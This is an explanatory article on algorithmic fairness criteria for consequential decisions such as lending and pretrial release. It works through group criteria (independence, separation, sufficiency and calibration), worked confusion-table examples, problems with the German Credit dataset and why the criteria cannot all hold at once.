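# Fairness criteria in machine learning for consequential decisions: group and individual definitions, and pre-, in- and post-processing methods

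## Decisions, predictions and the terms used to judge them

Fairness in machine learning is a field of research on models that help decide who gets a loan, a job interview, a welfare payment or release before trial. A machine learning model finds patterns in past cases and uses them to estimate something unknown about a new one. Such a model can be accurate on average and still serve some groups worse than others. Researchers define conditions that fair decisions should meet, known as fairness criteria, and design methods for meeting them. Psychometricians took up a similar question earlier, and have studied since the 1960s whether educational tests predict performance fairly, as Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) point out in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*.

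Most of this work concerns consequential decisions. Kilbertus (2021), in *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning*, uses the term for decisions that directly affect a person's well-being or livelihood, whether a machine learning system makes them or only informs them. Examples include decisions about lending, hiring, insurance and pretrial release. A translation program that assigns stereotyped genders to occupations may do harm, but the term does not cover it because the program makes no decision about a particular person.

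The term has also entered the law. Colorado's act on automated decisions takes effect on 1 January 2027 and replaces an earlier act that the state never implemented (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). It covers decisions on education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care, essential government services and public benefits (葉, 2026, *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任*). For the act to apply, a system's output must "materially influence" the decision, for instance by scoring, ranking or recommending. In August 2026 the state's attorney general published draft rules and asked for comments on where to set this threshold.

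### From features to a decision

A lender has some facts about each loan applicant, such as income, debts and credit history. These are the features, X. A protected attribute, A, such as sex or race, defines the groups to compare. The target, Y, is the recorded outcome that the lender wants to predict, with Y = 1 if the applicant repays and Y = 0 if the applicant defaults. The lender does not know Y when someone applies, so it uses a model trained on past loans to turn the features into a score, R, which estimates the probability that Y = 1. The lender approves everyone whose score reaches a chosen cut-off. The decision is Ŷ, with Ŷ = 1 for approval and Ŷ = 0 for refusal.

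Here 1 always stands for the good outcome or the favourable decision. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023) warn in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook, that models of loan default commonly treat default as the "positive" class instead. This swaps the meanings of false positive and false negative and often causes confusion.

Many papers go straight from prediction to decision, as if the one settled the other. Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz (2023), in *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers*, show with a small calculation why it does not. Let p be the probability that an applicant repays, α the lender's profit if so, β its loss if the applicant defaults, and γ what it could earn by putting the money elsewhere. Approving the loan brings an expected pα − (1 − p)β, and refusing it brings γ. Approval therefore pays when

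p > (β + γ) / (α + β).

The model supplies only p, and the other three numbers come from the lender's business. In a credit-scoring example, Barocas and colleagues assume that a default costs six times what a repaid loan earns. With γ = 0, the cut-off is then 6/7, or about 86%. If a default cost only three times what a repaid loan earns, the cut-off would fall to 75%, and the lender would approve more people with the same model, perhaps with a different mix of groups. A system that meets a fairness criterion at one cut-off may fail it at another, which is why Scantamburlo and colleagues hold that fairness is a property of the whole decision system and not of the prediction model.

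Some philosophers would dispute that conclusion. They argue that a person can wrong others just by believing certain things about them, and on that view a prediction might be unjust before anyone acts on it. Scantamburlo and colleagues acknowledge the debate but do not pursue it. For loans and bail, their position seems more useful, since the harm in question comes from the refusal or detention.

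Like the cut-off, the set of possible decisions is chosen outside the model. Mitchell and colleagues note that a lender could offer longer terms or lower interest rather than only approve or refuse a loan, and that a court could send text reminders of hearings or pay for childcare instead of detaining people who might miss a date. A fairness criterion can be used to assess how a system distributes the available decisions, but not whether those were the right options.

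### What the target leaves out

The recorded target is usually a proxy for something harder to measure. Kilbertus gives the example of an employer who measures a worker's overall value by the revenue the worker generates. A university may likewise reduce the aims of higher education to the future grades of the students it admits. Mitchell and colleagues use "omitted payoff bias" for the shortfall that results when a decision maker pursues a broad goal through one narrow, measured outcome.

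Even "default" can cover more than failure to repay the loan in question. In the American credit data that Barocas and colleagues analyse, the bad outcome means that a person was at least 90 days late on one or more accounts, or had a new public record item or collection agency account. Someone could repay a loan in full and still be counted as defaulting because of an unrelated bill. Such errors can also affect some groups more than others. Mitchell and colleagues observe that records of past repayment often cover only formal banks, and so understate the reliability of immigrant communities that have relied more on informal lending.

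The decisions themselves create a further gap, because a lender never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Kilbertus simulated its effects with data on FICO scores, a widely used American credit score. In the simulation, a bank wants at least 70% of its loans repaid. It begins by lending only above some starting score, trains a model on the repayments it observes, and then uses that model to decide on everyone. Starting scores of 650 or more led to rules that were essentially useless to the bank, and collecting more data of the same kind did not help, because the bank still had no evidence about the people it had turned away. Kilbertus's remedy is to approve applicants at every score with at least some small probability, so that the bank can learn whether they repay, although some of those loans will go bad.

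### Counting right and wrong decisions

To define the usual measures, we can ignore these gaps and assume that everyone's outcome is known. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups, a and b, apply for a loan. In group a, 600 would repay, and in group b, 300 would. The lender approves 480 repayers and 80 defaulters in group a, and 240 repayers and 140 defaulters in group b. A table that counts people by decision and outcome is called a confusion table.

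| Group a | Would repay (Y = 1) | Would default (Y = 0) | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Approved (Ŷ = 1) | 480 | 80 | 560 |
| Refused (Ŷ = 0) | 120 | 320 | 440 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

| Group b | Would repay (Y = 1) | Would default (Y = 0) | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Approved (Ŷ = 1) | 240 | 140 | 380 |
| Refused (Ŷ = 0) | 60 | 560 | 620 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

An applicant who is approved and repays is a true positive, and one who is approved and defaults is a false positive. A refused applicant who would have repaid is a false negative, and one who would have defaulted is a true negative. A real lender could fill in only the "approved" row of each table.

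Each standard rate divides one of these counts by a total. In the formulas below, P stands for probability and the vertical bar means "given", so P(Ŷ = 1 \| Y = 1) is the probability of approval given that the applicant would repay.

| Measure | Formula | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Base rate | P(Y = 1) | 60% | 30% |
| Approval rate | P(Ŷ = 1) | 56% | 38% |
| True positive rate | P(Ŷ = 1 \| Y = 1) | 80% | 80% |
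| False positive rate | P(Ŷ = 1 \| Y = 0) | 20% | 20% |
| Positive predictive value | P(Y = 1 \| Ŷ = 1) | 85.7% | 63.2% |
| Negative predictive value | P(Y = 0 \| Ŷ = 0) | 72.7% | 90.3% |

The true positive rate and the positive predictive value are easy to mix up because they have the same numerator, the number of approved people who would repay. In group a, that number is 480. The true positive rate divides it by the 600 people who would repay, and the positive predictive value divides it by the 560 people the lender approved. Applicants who know they will repay care about the true positive rate, while a lender reviewing its loans cares about the positive predictive value. The best-known group criteria require groups to have equal approval rates, equal true and false positive rates, or equal positive and negative predictive values.

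All of these rates treat people in the same cell as interchangeable. Mitchell and colleagues point out that refusing someone a loan for education probably does more harm than refusing someone else a similar sum for a holiday home, but each refusal counts as one false negative in the table.

### Ways of sorting the criteria

Researchers have proposed dozens of fairness criteria and use inconsistent names for them, so it is easier to classify a criterion by asking a few questions about it than by its name.

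One difference among fairness criteria is whether they compare groups or individuals. Group criteria compare statistics, such as those in the table above, across groups. Individual criteria apply to particular people and may require, for example, that two similar applicants receive similar decisions. Kilbertus remarks that personal complaints about unfairness usually take this comparative form, as when a Black applicant refused a loan points to a white neighbour with similar finances who got one.

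Criteria also differ in what one must know to check them. Barocas and colleagues call a criterion observational if it is a property of the joint distribution of X, A, R and Y, that is, of how often each combination of their values occurs. With decisions in place of scores, the eight inner cells of the two lending tables are enough to check any criterion that involves only A, Y and Ŷ. Observational criteria have a great practical advantage, because an auditor can check them without access to the model's workings or a theory of how society produced the data.

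The drawback is that different causes can produce the same numbers. Kilbertus discusses a study of admissions at Berkeley, where women had a lower overall admission rate than men but had applied to more competitive departments. After adjustment for choice of department, women's admission rate was slightly higher than men's. Whether the overall gap is unfair depends partly on whether one accepts choice of department as an innocent explanation. Kilbertus is wary of accepting it, because some departments may have discouraged women from applying.

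Kilbertus also proves that the difficulty is general by constructing two imaginary worlds. In the first, the protected attribute affects a feature that everybody accepts as a fair basis for decisions, and the best possible score is that feature. In the second, the best possible score is the sum of the protected attribute and a different feature, and this sum always equals the accepted feature. The variables have the same joint distribution in both worlds, so no observational criterion can tell the worlds apart, although the protected attribute enters the score directly only in the second.

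Causal criteria can separate such cases because they depend on what would happen to the decision if something else changed. They require a causal model, which is a set of claims about which variables influence which, and data alone are often not enough to determine whether those claims are true. Some criteria that go beyond the joint distribution are not causal. For example, requiring similar decisions for similar people depends on someone supplying a similarity metric, which measures how alike two people are for the task at hand.

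Criteria also differ in whether they judge outcomes or procedure. Equal approval rates are an outcome criterion, while a rule that forbids the model to use the protected attribute is a procedural one. That rule is weak, since other features, such as a person's name, may reveal the same information. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes how a model can produce equal approval rates while treating groups differently. It might favour a group on one feature and penalise it on another, so that the effects cancel. Ferrara's test for this measures how much each feature contributed to each decision, then trains a second model to guess the person's group from those contributions. If the guesses beat chance, the first model is judged to treat the groups differently. This standard is demanding, because a model that uses income in the same way for everyone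 could fail where incomes differ between groups.

These divisions cut across one another. Requiring equal approval rates is a group criterion that is observational and concerns outcomes. Counterfactual fairness, which requires that a person would have received the same decision had their protected attribute been different, is individual and causal. Not all causal criteria are about individuals, however. Kilbertus proposes one that requires the overall probability of approval to stay the same when someone intervenes on a stand-in for the protected attribute, such as the name on an application. Experimenters can carry out this kind of intervention in practice. In a randomised study that Kilbertus cites, job applications with typically white-sounding names received considerably more callbacks than those with African-American-sounding names.

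### Criteria and methods

The terms pre-processing, in-processing and post-processing classify methods by the stage at which somebody intervenes, regardless of which criterion that person is trying to meet. Kilbertus therefore treats them as "orthogonal" to the choice of criterion.

Suppose the lender wants equal approval rates. It could transform the training data so that the features no longer carry information about the protected attribute, which is pre-processing. It could add a constraint on approval rates when training the model, which is in-processing. Or it could leave the trained model unchanged and set a different cut-off for each group, which is post-processing. All three methods target the same criterion, but group-specific cut-offs can also serve other criteria, such as equal true positive rates.

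The choice of stage affects who has to act. Scantamburlo and colleagues observe that the people who build a model often work in a different department or company from the people who use it. For example, a software firm may supply the scores while a bank's managers set the cut-off. In that case, changes to the data or the training can satisfy a fairness criterion only if the managers apply the decision rule the firm assumed.

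## Group fairness: equal approval rates, error rates and predictive values

Most group criteria are versions of three conditions, which researchers call independence, separation and sufficiency. Two variables are statistically independent, written ⊥, if the value of one gives no information about the other. They are conditionally independent given a third variable if this is true among people who share the same value of the third. For example, R ⊥ A | Y means that the score R gives no information about group membership A, either among people who would repay or among people who would default.

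| Criterion | Condition on the score | Condition on a yes-or-no decision | Lending example (group a, group b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | R ⊥ A | Equal approval rates | Fails: 56%, 38% |
| Separation | R ⊥ A \| Y | Equal true and false positive rates | Holds: 80%, 80% and 20%, 20% |
| Sufficiency | Y ⊥ A \| R | Equal positive and negative predictive values | Fails: 85.7%, 63.2% and 72.7%, 90.3% |

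Chouldechova and Roth (2018), in *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*, observe that most of the literature relies on group fairness criteria, which are attractive because they are simple and easy to check. But these criteria protect only the "average" member of a group. A lender could meet any of them and still treat a particular applicant or subgroup badly.

### Independence

For a yes-or-no decision, independence requires that

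P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b).

The lender's approval rates for the two groups differ by 18 percentage points. To equalize them with the same total of 940 loans, the lender would have to approve 470 people in each group. Only 300 people in group b would repay, so at least 170 of its loans would default, however good the model.

One argument for independence is that all groups have an equal claim to loans or jobs, so a decision maker should allocate them in proportion. Barocas and colleagues mention this argument in *Classification* and add that the criterion is also popular because it is often the easiest to handle mathematically. Its formula does not contain the outcome Y, so a lender can check it on every applicant, including those it refused, and mistakes in the recorded outcomes cannot distort the result.

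The same feature makes the criterion easy to abuse. Barocas and colleagues imagine a company that selects carefully among applicants from group a and carelessly among applicants from group b, but hires the same share of each. Suppose 100 people apply from each group, half of each group is qualified, and the company hires 20 from each. Careful selection might yield 18 qualified people from group a, while random selection would yield about 10 from group b. Approval rates are equal, but the people hired from group b will perform worse on average, giving the company a record that seems to justify hiring fewer people from that group. This can happen without malice if the company has mostly hired from group a in the past and knows better what to look for there. Barocas and colleagues compare it to the "glass cliff", the finding that struggling firms are more likely to appoint women and people of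 colour as chief executives.

The example shows that equal approval rates are not enough for fairness, but not that unequal rates are harmless. Comparing hiring rates among qualified applicants would also reveal the unfairness, because the employer hires 36% of the qualified applicants in group a and only 20% of those in group b. But this second test requires finding out which of the rejected applicants were qualified.

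Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, raise a different objection to independence. A lender with perfect foresight would approve exactly the people who will repay, 60% of group a and 30% of group b. They think such a lender could hardly be called discriminatory, yet independence forbids these approvals. Someone who believes that past discrimination caused the difference in repayment may find this argument less convincing.

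#### Approximate and conditional versions

Exact equality is rare in practice, so most applications allow some difference between groups. The difference form limits the gap between approval rates, which is 18 points in this example. The ratio form divides the lower rate by the higher, which gives 38/56, or 0.68. It requires this ratio to exceed a minimum such as 0.8, which some researchers link to the four-fifths rule in American discrimination law.

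The way a disparity is measured can greatly change how large it appears. If a lender approves 98% of one group and 96% of another, the approval rates differ by 2 points and their ratio is 0.98, but the second group's refusal rate is twice the first's. Another option is to limit the mutual information between the score and the group, which measures how much one variable reveals about the other. It equals zero exactly when independence holds, and it can handle scores and more than two groups.

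All these versions count every approval as equally good for the person approved. Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, give the example of a medical treatment that helps patients who have a disease and harms those who do not. Following earlier work by Baumann and colleagues, they assign a value to each combination of decision and outcome and compare the average value across groups. In the lending example, if a loan is worth +1 to a borrower who repays and −1 to one who defaults, and a refusal is worth 0, the average is 0.40 in group a and 0.10 in group b. The gap of 0.30 is wider than the gap in approval rates. The values of +1, −1 and 0 are invented, and an analyst would have to justify the ones they chose in practice.

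Another version compares only people who are alike in some respect that seems a legitimate basis for the decision. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, call this conditional statistical parity. If L stands for the legitimate factors, it requires for every value l that

P(Ŷ = 1 | L = l, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | L = l, A = b).

In their example, courts would detain black and white defendants with the same number of prior convictions at equal rates. They consider this criterion better than only forbidding an algorithm to use race, because such a ban may not reduce racial disparities.

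Whether a rule passes depends on what goes into L. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) recounts the case of the Duke Power Company, which from 1955 required a high school diploma for promotion. The rule drastically limited the number of black employees eligible for promotion. In 1971 the US Supreme Court found that the diploma had little relation to job performance and held the rule unlawful. An auditor who had put education into L would have found no problem with the rule, since it treated everyone without a diploma the same way.

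### Separation

Separation requires independence among people with the same outcome. For yes-or-no decisions this gives two equations:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = b)

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = b)

The first equates true positive rates and the second equates false positive rates. Both hold in the lending example, so the gap in approval rates comes entirely from the different shares of repayers. The approval rate is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40% = 56% in group a and 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 70% = 38% in group b.

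Hardt and colleagues proposed this criterion as equalized odds, along with a weaker version, equal opportunity, which requires only equal true positive rates. If the lender approved 210 defaulters in group b instead of 140, the false positive rate there would rise to 30% and separation would fail. Equal opportunity would still hold, because people who would repay would have the same 80% chance of a loan in both groups. Equal opportunity is suitable where wrongful refusal is the main harm. Another weaker version requires only equal false positive rates. For scores, separation can be weakened to require only that people with the same outcome receive the same average score in each group.

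#### The case for equal error rates

Unlike independence, separation always permits a perfect predictor. It also changes who bears the harm from an imperfect one. Suppose a lender has thin credit files on group b, so it is worse at identifying who will repay in that group than in group a. Without a constraint, much of the harm falls on creditworthy people in group b, whom the lender wrongly refuses. Under separation, the lender cannot profit from its better predictions in group a until it predicts equally well in group b, which gives it a reason to collect better data. Hardt and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden of uncertainty from the protected group to the decision maker.

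COMPAS, a court tool that scores American defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending, made unequal error rates a public issue. According to an analysis that Corbett-Davies and colleagues cite, among defendants in Broward County, Florida, who did not reoffend, black defendants were more than twice as likely as white defendants to have been labelled risky. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) shows that the imbalance persists across the whole range of cut-offs for "high risk".

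#### What a gap in error rates can mean

Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that such gaps are poor evidence of discrimination, because they can appear even when a decision maker holds everyone to the same standard. For example, suppose a lender knows each applicant's true chance of repaying and approves everyone above 75%. In group a, 500 applicants have a 90% chance and 500 have a 50% chance. In group b, 200 have a 90% chance and 800 have a 50% chance. The lender approves only the applicants with a 90% chance, so the true positive rate is 64% in group a (450 of 700 repayers) and 31% in group b (180 of 580).

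This problem is called infra-marginality. Whether a lender discriminates depends on where it sets the approval threshold, at the margin, but error rates average over everyone above or below that threshold, so they vary with the mix of applicants.

Corbett-Davies and Goel also challenge the claim that equal error rates encourage better prediction. They fitted a model of violent reoffending to the Broward County data and measured its accuracy by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen reoffender gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The model was about equally accurate for black defendants (0.76) and white defendants (0.75), yet far more black defendants who would not reoffend fell above the cut-off for detention. They then made the model less accurate for black defendants by pooling low-risk and high-risk people and giving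 them all their average score. This equalized the false positive rates, which better data might not have done, but only once the AUC for black defendants had dropped to 0.57.

Barocas and colleagues defend separation by replying that mistakes still harm someone, and that higher error rates may add to the harm suffered by already disadvantaged groups. If a decision maker cannot reduce the errors in one group, they think this raises the question of whether it should use machine learning for the decision at all. A large gap in error rates is a good reason to investigate, but the gap alone does not show whether the cause is the cut-off, the model or the mix of people. The absence of a gap is not conclusive either, because error rates can be equal overall and still differ among people with similar criminal records, as *Fair prediction with disparate impact* notes.

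#### When the target records an injustice

Separation treats Y as a measure of what people deserve, which is a serious weakness where the recorded outcome reflects past unfairness. Chouldechova and Roth give the example of reoffending, where the data record who was arrested, not who committed a crime. There is reason to believe that arrest records, especially for drug offences, are skewed towards more heavily policed minorities.

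Separation can mislead when the records miss more offences in one group than in the other. Suppose two groups each contain 1,000 released defendants, and 300 people in each commit a new offence. The police arrest 100 of the offenders in group a and 200 in group b, so the records show no new offence for 900 people in group a and 800 in group b. Now suppose a tool recommends release for 90% of the people with no recorded new offence and 30% of the rest, in both groups. The tool satisfies separation, but it recommends release for 84% of group a and only 78% of group b, although the two groups reoffended at the same rate.

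*Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of the data that fairness researchers use, makes the same point about the COMPAS data. A model with equal true positive rates on those data is fair with respect to recorded arrests, but not necessarily with respect to crime.

Barocas and colleagues accept the concern but note that it applies equally to any model trained on such a target. They suggest that if nobody can agree on an adequate target, it may be right to stop using supervised learning for that decision. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe the less drastic approach of predicting outcomes that are harder to distort, such as arrests for violent crime instead of minor offences. Both replies seem reasonable, but each is a concession that separation alone cannot detect a biased target.

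### Sufficiency and calibration

Sufficiency reverses the roles of outcome and score. It requires that for every score r,

P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = b).

In other words, once the lender knows an applicant's score, knowing the applicant's group would not improve its estimate of whether the applicant will repay. For yes-or-no decisions, this means equal positive and negative predictive values across groups. In the lending example, both values differ between the groups. Of those approved, 14% default in group a and 37% in group b.

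Predictive parity is a weaker version of sufficiency that requires only equal positive predictive values. Suppose the lender found a way to refuse 100 of the 140 defaulters it now approves in group b, without refusing any more applicants who would repay. Its positive predictive value there would rise to 240/280, or 85.7%, the same as in group a. Predictive parity would hold, but sufficiency would not, because the negative predictive values would still differ, at 72.7% in group a and 91.7% in group b. The lender would also no longer satisfy separation, because the false positive rate in group b would fall to 5.7%, against 20% in group a.

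#### How calibration relates to sufficiency

A score is calibrated if it can be read as a probability, so that 70% of the people who score 0.7 repay. Calibration by group requires this within each group:

P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a) = r, for every score r and every group a.

Calibration across the whole population does not guarantee calibration within each group. Suppose equal numbers of people from groups a and b receive a score of 0.7, and 80% of them repay in group a but only 60% in group b. Overall, 70% repay, which matches the score, but the score is too low for group a and too high for group b.

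Calibration by group implies sufficiency, because if people who score r repay at rate r in every group, the rate is the same across groups. The converse holds after relabelling the scores. Suppose that people who score 0.8 repay 70% of the time in both groups. Sufficiency holds at that score but calibration does not, and changing the label from 0.8 to 0.7 makes it calibrated. *Classification* proves the general case by replacing each score r with ℓ(r), the repayment rate among people with that score. Under sufficiency this rate is the same in every group, so the new score ℓ(R) is calibrated by group. Old scores with the same repayment rate merge into one new score. Barocas and colleagues conclude that the two notions are essentially equivalent. Neither guarantees anything about an individual, because even if 70% of the people who score 0.7 repay, any one of them may be a much better or worse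 risk.

If a score satisfies independence or separation, so does any decision made by applying one cut-off to everybody, but a calibrated score can produce decisions that violate sufficiency. With a cut-off of 80%, for example, approved applicants might mostly score about 95% in one group and about 85% in the other, so the positive predictive values would differ. The lending tables therefore do not show whether the lender's underlying score is calibrated.

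#### Why a score should mean the same thing for everyone

Corbett-Davies and Goel doubt that a score without this property can be said to measure risk. In their example, women in Broward County with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended less than 50% of the time, while men with the same score did so more than 60% of the time. Women who scored 7 reoffended about as often as men who scored 5. A judge who treated equal scores as equal risk would detain some women while releasing men who posed a greater risk. Wisconsin uses separate tools for women and men to avoid this, so the remedy openly uses the protected attribute.

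The same scores did much better in comparisons between black and white defendants. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* finds that COMPAS is approximately calibrated by race and satisfies predictive parity at high-risk cut-offs of 4 or above. The tool was fair by this standard, although its error rates differed sharply by race.

#### How often it comes free

Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, ask whether requiring calibration would change anything, given that ordinary training tends to produce it. Suppose a score of 0.7 corresponded to 80% repayment in one group and 60% in the other. A model that could tell the groups apart would reduce its average error by giving them different scores. Training to minimise error therefore pushes the model towards sufficiency, even if nobody is aiming for fairness.

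The authors make this precise with a "sufficiency gap". For each person, take the repayment rate among everyone with the same score, and then the rate among members of that person's own group with the same score. The gap is the average absolute difference between the two. They prove that for the usual squared error,

sufficiency gap ≤ 4 √(L − L*),

where L is the model's average error and L* is the error of the best possible score based on the features and the group together. If the model comes within 0.0001 of the best possible error, the gap is at most 0.04. The gap will be small if the type of model is flexible enough, there are enough training examples, and the features reveal group membership well enough.

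They tested this on Adult, a dataset of 48,842 people from 1994 American census records, by predicting whether each person earns more than $50,000 a year. A standard logistic regression was close to calibrated by sex and by race, and removing the protected attribute from the features made it only slightly less calibrated. The sufficiency gap shrank as they added training examples, but the separation gap did not. Barocas and colleagues report a similar result for newer census data from California, Texas and Florida, where a different standard model was nearly calibrated for the three largest racial groups without any adjustment.

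Liu and colleagues conclude that calibration is an adequate standard of fairness only for those who would be content with ordinary machine learning given enough data. They seem right about calibration as a goal, but it is still worth checking. Calibration fails for women's scores in COMPAS, a widely used tool, and a lender that buys scores from a supplier cannot assume that the theorem's conditions hold for its own applicants.

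#### A calibrated way to discriminate

A more troubling objection to calibration is that a bank could satisfy it while deliberately discriminating. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that wants to avoid lending to black applicants, who mostly live in neighbourhoods with high default rates. The bank scores people by neighbourhood alone and ignores their income and credit history. Its scores are calibrated because black and white applicants in the same neighbourhood default equally often.

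Suppose half the applicants in one such neighbourhood have a 95% chance of repaying and half have a 45% chance. The bank gives all of them a score of 70%. This score is perfectly calibrated, since 70% of them would repay. But with a cut-off of 75%, the bank refuses them all, including the half with a 95% chance of repaying. The practice resembles redlining, the illegal refusal of loans to whole districts. An inexperienced modeller who left out important features could produce the same effect by accident.

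Corbett-Davies and Goel still regard calibration as generally desirable, but only as a weak guarantee. They recommend using all available information to estimate each person's risk. An auditor trying to catch the redlining bank must therefore check which features it left out, because comparing its scores with outcomes will not reveal the problem.

### One classifier, several verdicts

In *Fairness Definitions Explained*, Verma and Rubin (2018) applied many of these criteria to a single model. They used German Credit, a public dataset of 1,000 loans that lists 20 facts about each borrower and whether the credit turned out good or bad. They trained a logistic regression on 90% of the data and tested it on the remaining 10%, repeating this ten times with a different test portion each time. They compared the results for married or divorced men with those for married or divorced women because,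 according to its documentation, the dataset contained no single women.

| Measure | Men | Women | Verma and Rubin's verdict |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Approval rate | 0.81 | 0.75 | Independence fails |
| Approval rate, given loan amount, credit history, employment and age | 0.46 | 0.49 | Conditional statistical parity holds |
| True positive rate | 0.86 | 0.86 | Equal opportunity holds |
| False positive rate | 0.70 | 0.55 | Separation fails |
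| Positive predictive value | 0.73 | 0.74 | Predictive parity holds |
| Negative predictive value | 0.49 | 0.63 | Sufficiency fails |

These failures favour different groups. Judged by false positive rates, the model appears to favour men, since it approves 70% of men with bad credit and only 55% of women with bad credit. Judged by negative predictive values, it appears to favour women, since 51% of the men it refuses have good credit, compared with 37% of the women it refuses.

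Some of the verdicts also depend on the tolerance chosen. Verma and Rubin treat a difference of 0.03 as minor and a difference of 0.06 as a failure, without stating a general rule. The approval rates of 0.75 and 0.81 differ by 0.06, but their ratio is 0.93, which would easily pass a minimum of 0.8. Verma and Rubin also found that women and men with the same score had similar outcomes at scores of about 0.5 and above, but not at low scores. Among people who scored about 0.1, all the men but only 30% of the women had good credit. Such extreme figures probably come from very few people.

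A more basic problem is that the dataset does not record sex in a usable form. It combines sex and marital status in one variable, and the original documentation described the codes wrongly. UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected version of the dataset, explains that women who are not single share a code with single men. The group that Verma and Rubin took to be married or divorced women therefore includes single men, and the data provide no way to separate them. Their figures still illustrate the definitions well, but they are not evidence of how credit models treat women and men.

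Even with correct codes, the data would be of little use for studying loan applicants today, because they date from 1973 to 1975 and cover only people to whom the bank had already granted a loan. Bad credits also make up a far larger share of the data than of the bank's loans, which lowers the positive predictive values and raises the negative ones.

*A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021), published two years after the corrected version, repeats the mistake by splitting the combined variable into marital status and sex and treating sex as the protected attribute. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* counted 35 articles that used German Credit, making it the third most popular dataset in the field, and advises readers to regard any result based on the dataset's supposed sex variable as "noisy at best".

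## Why the group criteria cannot all hold at once

When base rates differ between groups, any two of independence, separation and sufficiency conflict under mild conditions, which Barocas and colleagues set out in *Classification*. A model that meets one of these criteria therefore usually fails the other two, so mixed results like those for the German credit model are normal.

| Criteria | They cannot both hold if |
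|---|---|
| Independence and sufficiency | base rates differ |
| Independence and separation | base rates differ, the target has only two values, and the score carries some information about it |
| Separation and sufficiency | base rates differ, and the decision has a false positive rate above zero |

### What equal approval rates rule out

Suppose the lender approves 47% of each group, which keeps the total at 940 loans. Under sufficiency, the same share of approved applicants repays in both groups (call it q), and the same share of refused applicants would have repaid (call it s). Both groups' base rates must then equal 0.47q + 0.53s, which is impossible because the base rates are 60% and 30%. The same argument applies to scores, because independence gives both groups the same mix of scores and sufficiency gives each score the same repayment rate in both groups.

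The conflict disappears if the lender keeps only the half of sufficiency that requires equal positive predictive values. *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) shows that these can coexist with equal approval rates even when base rates differ. For example, the lender could approve 300 people in each group, of whom 240 repay. The positive predictive value is 80% in both groups, but the lender approves 40% of the repayers in group a and 80% in group b. Group a's true positive rate is half that of group b because its base rate is double. The further apart the base rates are, the more creditworthy people the lender has to refuse in the group with the higher base rate.

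Independence and separation conflict for a different reason. A group with base rate p has an approval rate of

FPR + p × (TPR − FPR),

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. If separation holds, the approval rates of the two groups differ by (difference in base rates) × (TPR − FPR). In the original lending example, this is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, which is exactly the 18-point gap. The gap closes only if the lender approves repayers and defaulters at the same rate, as a lottery would. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, therefore recommend comparing base rates before relying on equal approval rates.

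This argument fails when the target has more than two values. Suppose 40% of applicants in group a would repay on time, 20% would repay late and 40% would default, while in group b the figures are 20%, 60% and 20%. If a lender approves 90% of those who would repay on time, 50% of those who would repay late and 10% of those who would default in each group, it satisfies separation, and it also satisfies independence because it approves 50% of each group.

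### Why equal error rates give unequal predictive values

The conflict between separation and sufficiency follows from the formula for the positive predictive value (PPV):

PPV = (TPR × p) / (TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)).

The numerator is the share of the group that the lender approves and that repays. The denominator adds the share that it approves and that defaults. Dividing the first share by the second gives a simpler version:

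PPV / (1 − PPV) = [p / (1 − p)] × [TPR / FPR].

The left side is the number of repayers for each defaulter among approved applicants. Under separation, TPR / FPR is the same in both groups. If the base rates differ, p / (1 − p) differs, so the predictive values must differ too.

In the lending example, TPR / FPR is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 in both groups. Group a has 1.5 repayers for each defaulter before any decision and 1.5 × 4 = 6 among those approved, which gives a PPV of 6/7, or 85.7%. Group b starts with 3/7 of a repayer for each defaulter and reaches 12/7 among those approved, which gives a PPV of 63.2%. To match group a's PPV, group b needs a TPR / FPR of 14, which is why its false positive rate fell to 5.7% in the earlier example of predictive parity. The lender could instead match the groups at 63.2% by making worse decisions in group a, where the false positive rate would have to rise to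 70%. Either change violates separation because the two groups would then have different false positive rates.

The simpler formula does not work when the false positive rate is zero. A cautious lender might approve half of the repayers and none of the defaulters in each group, which gives a PPV of 100% in both. Sufficiency would still fail, because the negative predictive value would be 57% in group a and 82% in group b. The two criteria hold together only if the lender is right about everyone or, in theory, wrong about everyone.

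*Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) extends the result to any number of outcomes and decisions. The extended result requires a group whose outcomes differ from those of the whole population. It also requires a decision received by some members of this group and by some people with each possible outcome.

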